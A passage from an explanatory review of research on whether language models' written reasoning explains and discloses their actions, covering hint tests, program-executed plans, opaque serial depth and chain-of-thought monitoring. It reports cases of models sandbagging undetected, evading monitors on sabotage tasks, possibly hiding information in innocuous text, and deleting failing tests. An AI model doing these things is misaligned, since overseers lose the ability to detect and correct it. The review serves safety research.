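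The last measure calculates the same direct and indirect effects as Paul and colleagues did, but for hints. Adding the hint while keeping the original trace gives the direct effect. Leaving the hint out but inserting the trace written with it gives the indirect effect.

When the hint was the professor's opinion, the indirect effect was above zero for all three models on all three sets of questions, so the traces helped produce the answer and did not only justify it afterwards. The direct effect was generally larger for the XML code, which gives the answer away, and the indirect effect was generally larger for the black squares. These results have the same weakness as the hint transplants by Macar and colleagues, because the researchers selected traces that had ended in the hinted answer.

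Part of the work was repeated with two larger models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-32B. On one set of questions, the share of traces that omitted the hint fell as low as 65%, and up to 72% of those traces counted as faithful under the filler test with the black squares. For Qwen3-32B with the XML code, the indirect effect was negative, which means its traces made the hinted answer less likely.

The language model that labeled which traces mentioned a hint was often wrong. Judged against human labels, only 36% of the traces it marked mentioned the hint, and it found only 31% of the traces that did. These errors nearly cancel in the total, so correcting for them would raise the count by about 16%. They matter more for individual traces, so the researchers repeated the filler and unlearning tests on traces that contained no words from the hint and reached the same conclusions.

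The reply shows that a trace can omit a hint and still affect the answer, so a missing hint doesn't prove that the trace had no effect. The reply doesn't show that traces disclose what influenced the answer. Zaman and Srivastava themselves describe the hint test as a useful measure of whether a model reports a known influence. Whatever it is called, someone needs that measure to find out whether an agent would disclose that a comment in a bug report influenced it.

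### When a program executes the plan

Omissions are possible because the model can always act on something other than its text. Developers can remove that possibility for part of the system. Foutter and colleagues, whose strictest definition of faithfulness came up in connection with driving, describe an agent that acts only through its text. For a plan z, an observation o and an action a, it satisfies

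p(a, z | o) = p(z | o) p(a | z).

In an ordinary agent the last factor is p(a | z, o), because the model still sees the observation when it acts. In the agent they describe, the observation affects the action only through the plan, so overwriting the plan changes the action accordingly. Training rarely produces a model that meets this condition, but a program that carries out a fixed list of steps meets it by design.

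This is an advantage over any experiment on a model's text. Swaps and removals give an average effect for the cases tested, with a margin of error. A developer can read a program's code and know what any edit to the plan would do, including untested ones. If a user deletes the step that uploads a file, the program won't upload it. If the plan was complete before the agent opened a file, an instruction that an attacker hid in that file can't add a step. When something goes wrong, the developer can find the step responsible without having to check whether the agent was following it.

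But the guarantee covers only what the program reads. Suppose a step says "Open config.py, because the error mentions a setting." The program uses only the command and the file name, so the reason after the comma could be false without changing what the program does. The guarantee also ends where the program hands a step to another language model.

Enforcement also doesn't explain why the planner, itself a language model, wrote that plan. A plan to delete three old test files fully explains the deletion, but it doesn't show whether the planner chose those files because they were obsolete or because they would have failed. To find out, a researcher has to run the same interventions on the planner that they would otherwise have run on the whole agent.

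Letting the model revise its plan weakens the explanation further, though revision probably accounted for some of the benefit in the experiments by Oota and colleagues. Each new plan explains only the steps that follow it, and the model's reason for changing the plan still has to be explained. A fixed plan avoids this problem but can't be adjusted when the model meets obstacles.

Enforced plans are therefore a good choice when people mainly need to know and control what an agent will do, for example before it makes a payment or changes a database. They help much less in judging the agent's motives.

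### Tasks that require writing

Studying tasks that a model can't do without writing out its reasoning also makes omissions harder. A transformer can carry out only a limited number of successive steps per token, so a longer computation has to pass through the text it writes.

A trace deserves more weight as an explanation when the agent can't reach the answer without reasoning, because later steps then have to use information in the trace. If the agent can answer without reasoning, the trace can contain anything. This fits the contrast Boppana and colleagues found between recall questions and hard science questions.

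Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, turn the argument into a number. They picture the model as a circuit of simple operations with at most two inputs each, such as an addition. Operations that don't depend on each other can run at the same time, so the depth of a circuit is the length of its longest path from input to output. For a function f,

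depth(f) = min over circuits C of (max over paths P in C of length(P)),

where the circuits must compute f and stay within a size limit. The limit excludes circuits that simply store the right output for every possible input, which would be shallow but astronomically large.

For example, adding four numbers takes two levels, because a circuit can add two pairs at once and then add the results. So a layer that multiplies four inputs by weights, adds them and applies an activation function has a depth of 1 + 2 + 1 = 4. Adding n numbers takes about log₂ n levels, so making a model wider increases its depth much less than adding layers does.

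Opaque serial depth is the largest number of computation steps that must happen one after another between two points that people can read. When a model reasons in words, every token is such a point, so the measure covers a single pass through the layers. The exact value depends on the shallowest circuit that computes the same function as the model. Finding that circuit is impractical, but the depth of any circuit that computes the function is an upper bound. For Google's Gemma 3 models, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated upper bounds of 4,490 for the 1-billion-parameter model and 11,662 for the 27-billion-parameter model. Doubling the length of the text adds only 20 to the larger model's bound.

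Other designs can do far more without writing anything readable. In the table, L is the number of layers, T the number of tokens, K the number of reasoning steps and D the size of the activations. The formulas show how depth grows, ignoring constant factors.

| Design | Opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer that reasons in words | L (log T + log D) |
| Model with recurrent blocks, which pass activations from token to token | (L + T) log D |
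| Model that reasons in activations instead of words | L K (log T + log D) |
| Model with a lasting memory made of activations | No limit in terms of L, T and D |

If the larger Gemma model took 1,000 reasoning steps in activations, its bound would rise from 11,662 to almost 12 million.

### What depth leaves out

Opaque serial depth depends on which points count as readable, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues give no formal rule for deciding this. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) proposes one. A point counts as readable if the model learned to produce human-understandable material there before any further training, if later changes have not added new kinds of output, and if nobody has modified the model to treat the tokens as another type of data. With this rule, developers can calculate the depth before they train a model.

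The drawback is that ordinary later training never changes the result, so a model's depth stays the same even if reinforcement learning turns its reasoning into gibberish. Sheffield and colleagues chose this deliberately and recommend measuring readability separately. Even readable text may not show the model's reasoning, because a transformer could in principle learn to hide information in innocent-looking words. So even if a task forces a model to write, people may not be able to understand what it writes.

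Depth is also an upper limit on how much a model can do without written reasoning, and models differ in how close they come to it. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, a post by draganover (2026) on the forum LessWrong, collects evidence that models do more without written reasoning when their base model predicts text better. This is usually measured by perplexity, where lower is better. Two models with the same depth can therefore need written reasoning for different tasks.

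No one knows how much depth a given task requires. Most of the 11,662 levels in the Gemma bound are used to add up products, so the figure is a poor guide to how many steps of human-like reasoning the model could take in one pass. The measure is most useful for comparing designs and for noticing when a company adopts a design that allows much more silent computation.

### Reading an agent's reasoning to monitor it

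A monitor can catch misbehavior even if the text does not cause the action, so it matters most that the text discloses problems in the rare cases where they occur. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, watching a model's reasoning can be far more effective than watching only its actions and outputs. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* recommends using this monitoring alongside other methods, because some misbehavior will go unnoticed.

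The argument from necessity suggests that monitoring will work best against attacks that require long planning. But many harmful actions are simple. Deliberately giving a wrong answer in a test, skipping a check or leaving a fault out of a report may need no more computation than one forward pass provides.

Recent results from OpenAI support the same conclusion. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on September 3 with its model GPT-6 Astra, reports that Astra is harder to monitor than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When evaluators pushed it to avoid detection, it could underperform on purpose without the monitors noticing, and it sometimes evaded them on sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign of hidden messages in ordinary-looking text, and infers that the risk may be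 largely limited to tasks that need less reasoning.

These findings come mostly from tests in which the evaluators told the model to evade monitoring, so they show what it can do, not how often it would do so unprompted. OpenAI also considers Astra better aligned than its predecessor. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior. If the system that raised the flags relied on the model's reasoning, some of this improvement could be due to Astra's reasoning being harder to monitor.

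Nobody outside OpenAI can say with confidence why monitorability fell. Press reports describe Astra as a looped transformer, which gains depth by running the same layers several times per token. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said that the depth of its current models is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Sheffield and colleagues think a two- or threefold increase in depth over OpenAI's previous models is possible, since those may have been shallower than GPT-4. The experts Fortune (2026) interviewed worried less about Astra than about other companies adopting the technique and taking it further.

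The trend may not depend on architecture alone. In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reported that better base models and some architectural changes improve what models can do without written reasoning, and that reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase models' control over that reasoning. The researchers call both measures imperfect but expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor. A later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, evades this kind of monitoring better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests, according to OpenAI documentation quoted in blogger thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

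Training may also be able to make models easier to monitor. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reward a model for reasoning that reduces uncertainty about its output. They tried this on three models that other training had made harder to monitor, and monitorability improved in all three. A model could earn this reward by stating a decision it had already made, without giving the reasons for it. That would help a monitor predict the action, but it would not make the reasoning a better explanation.

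The experiments on swapped reasoning offer limited guidance about systems like Astra, because most of them used far smaller models, often with 20 billion parameters or fewer. More capable models tend to depend less on their reasoning for any given task, which would weaken the effects of swapping it. But people also give them harder tasks, where they may depend on it as much as the small models did. A company that relies on reading its agents' reasoning would have to repeat the interventions on its own models, using tasks like those it wants to monitor, and again after each major change in training.
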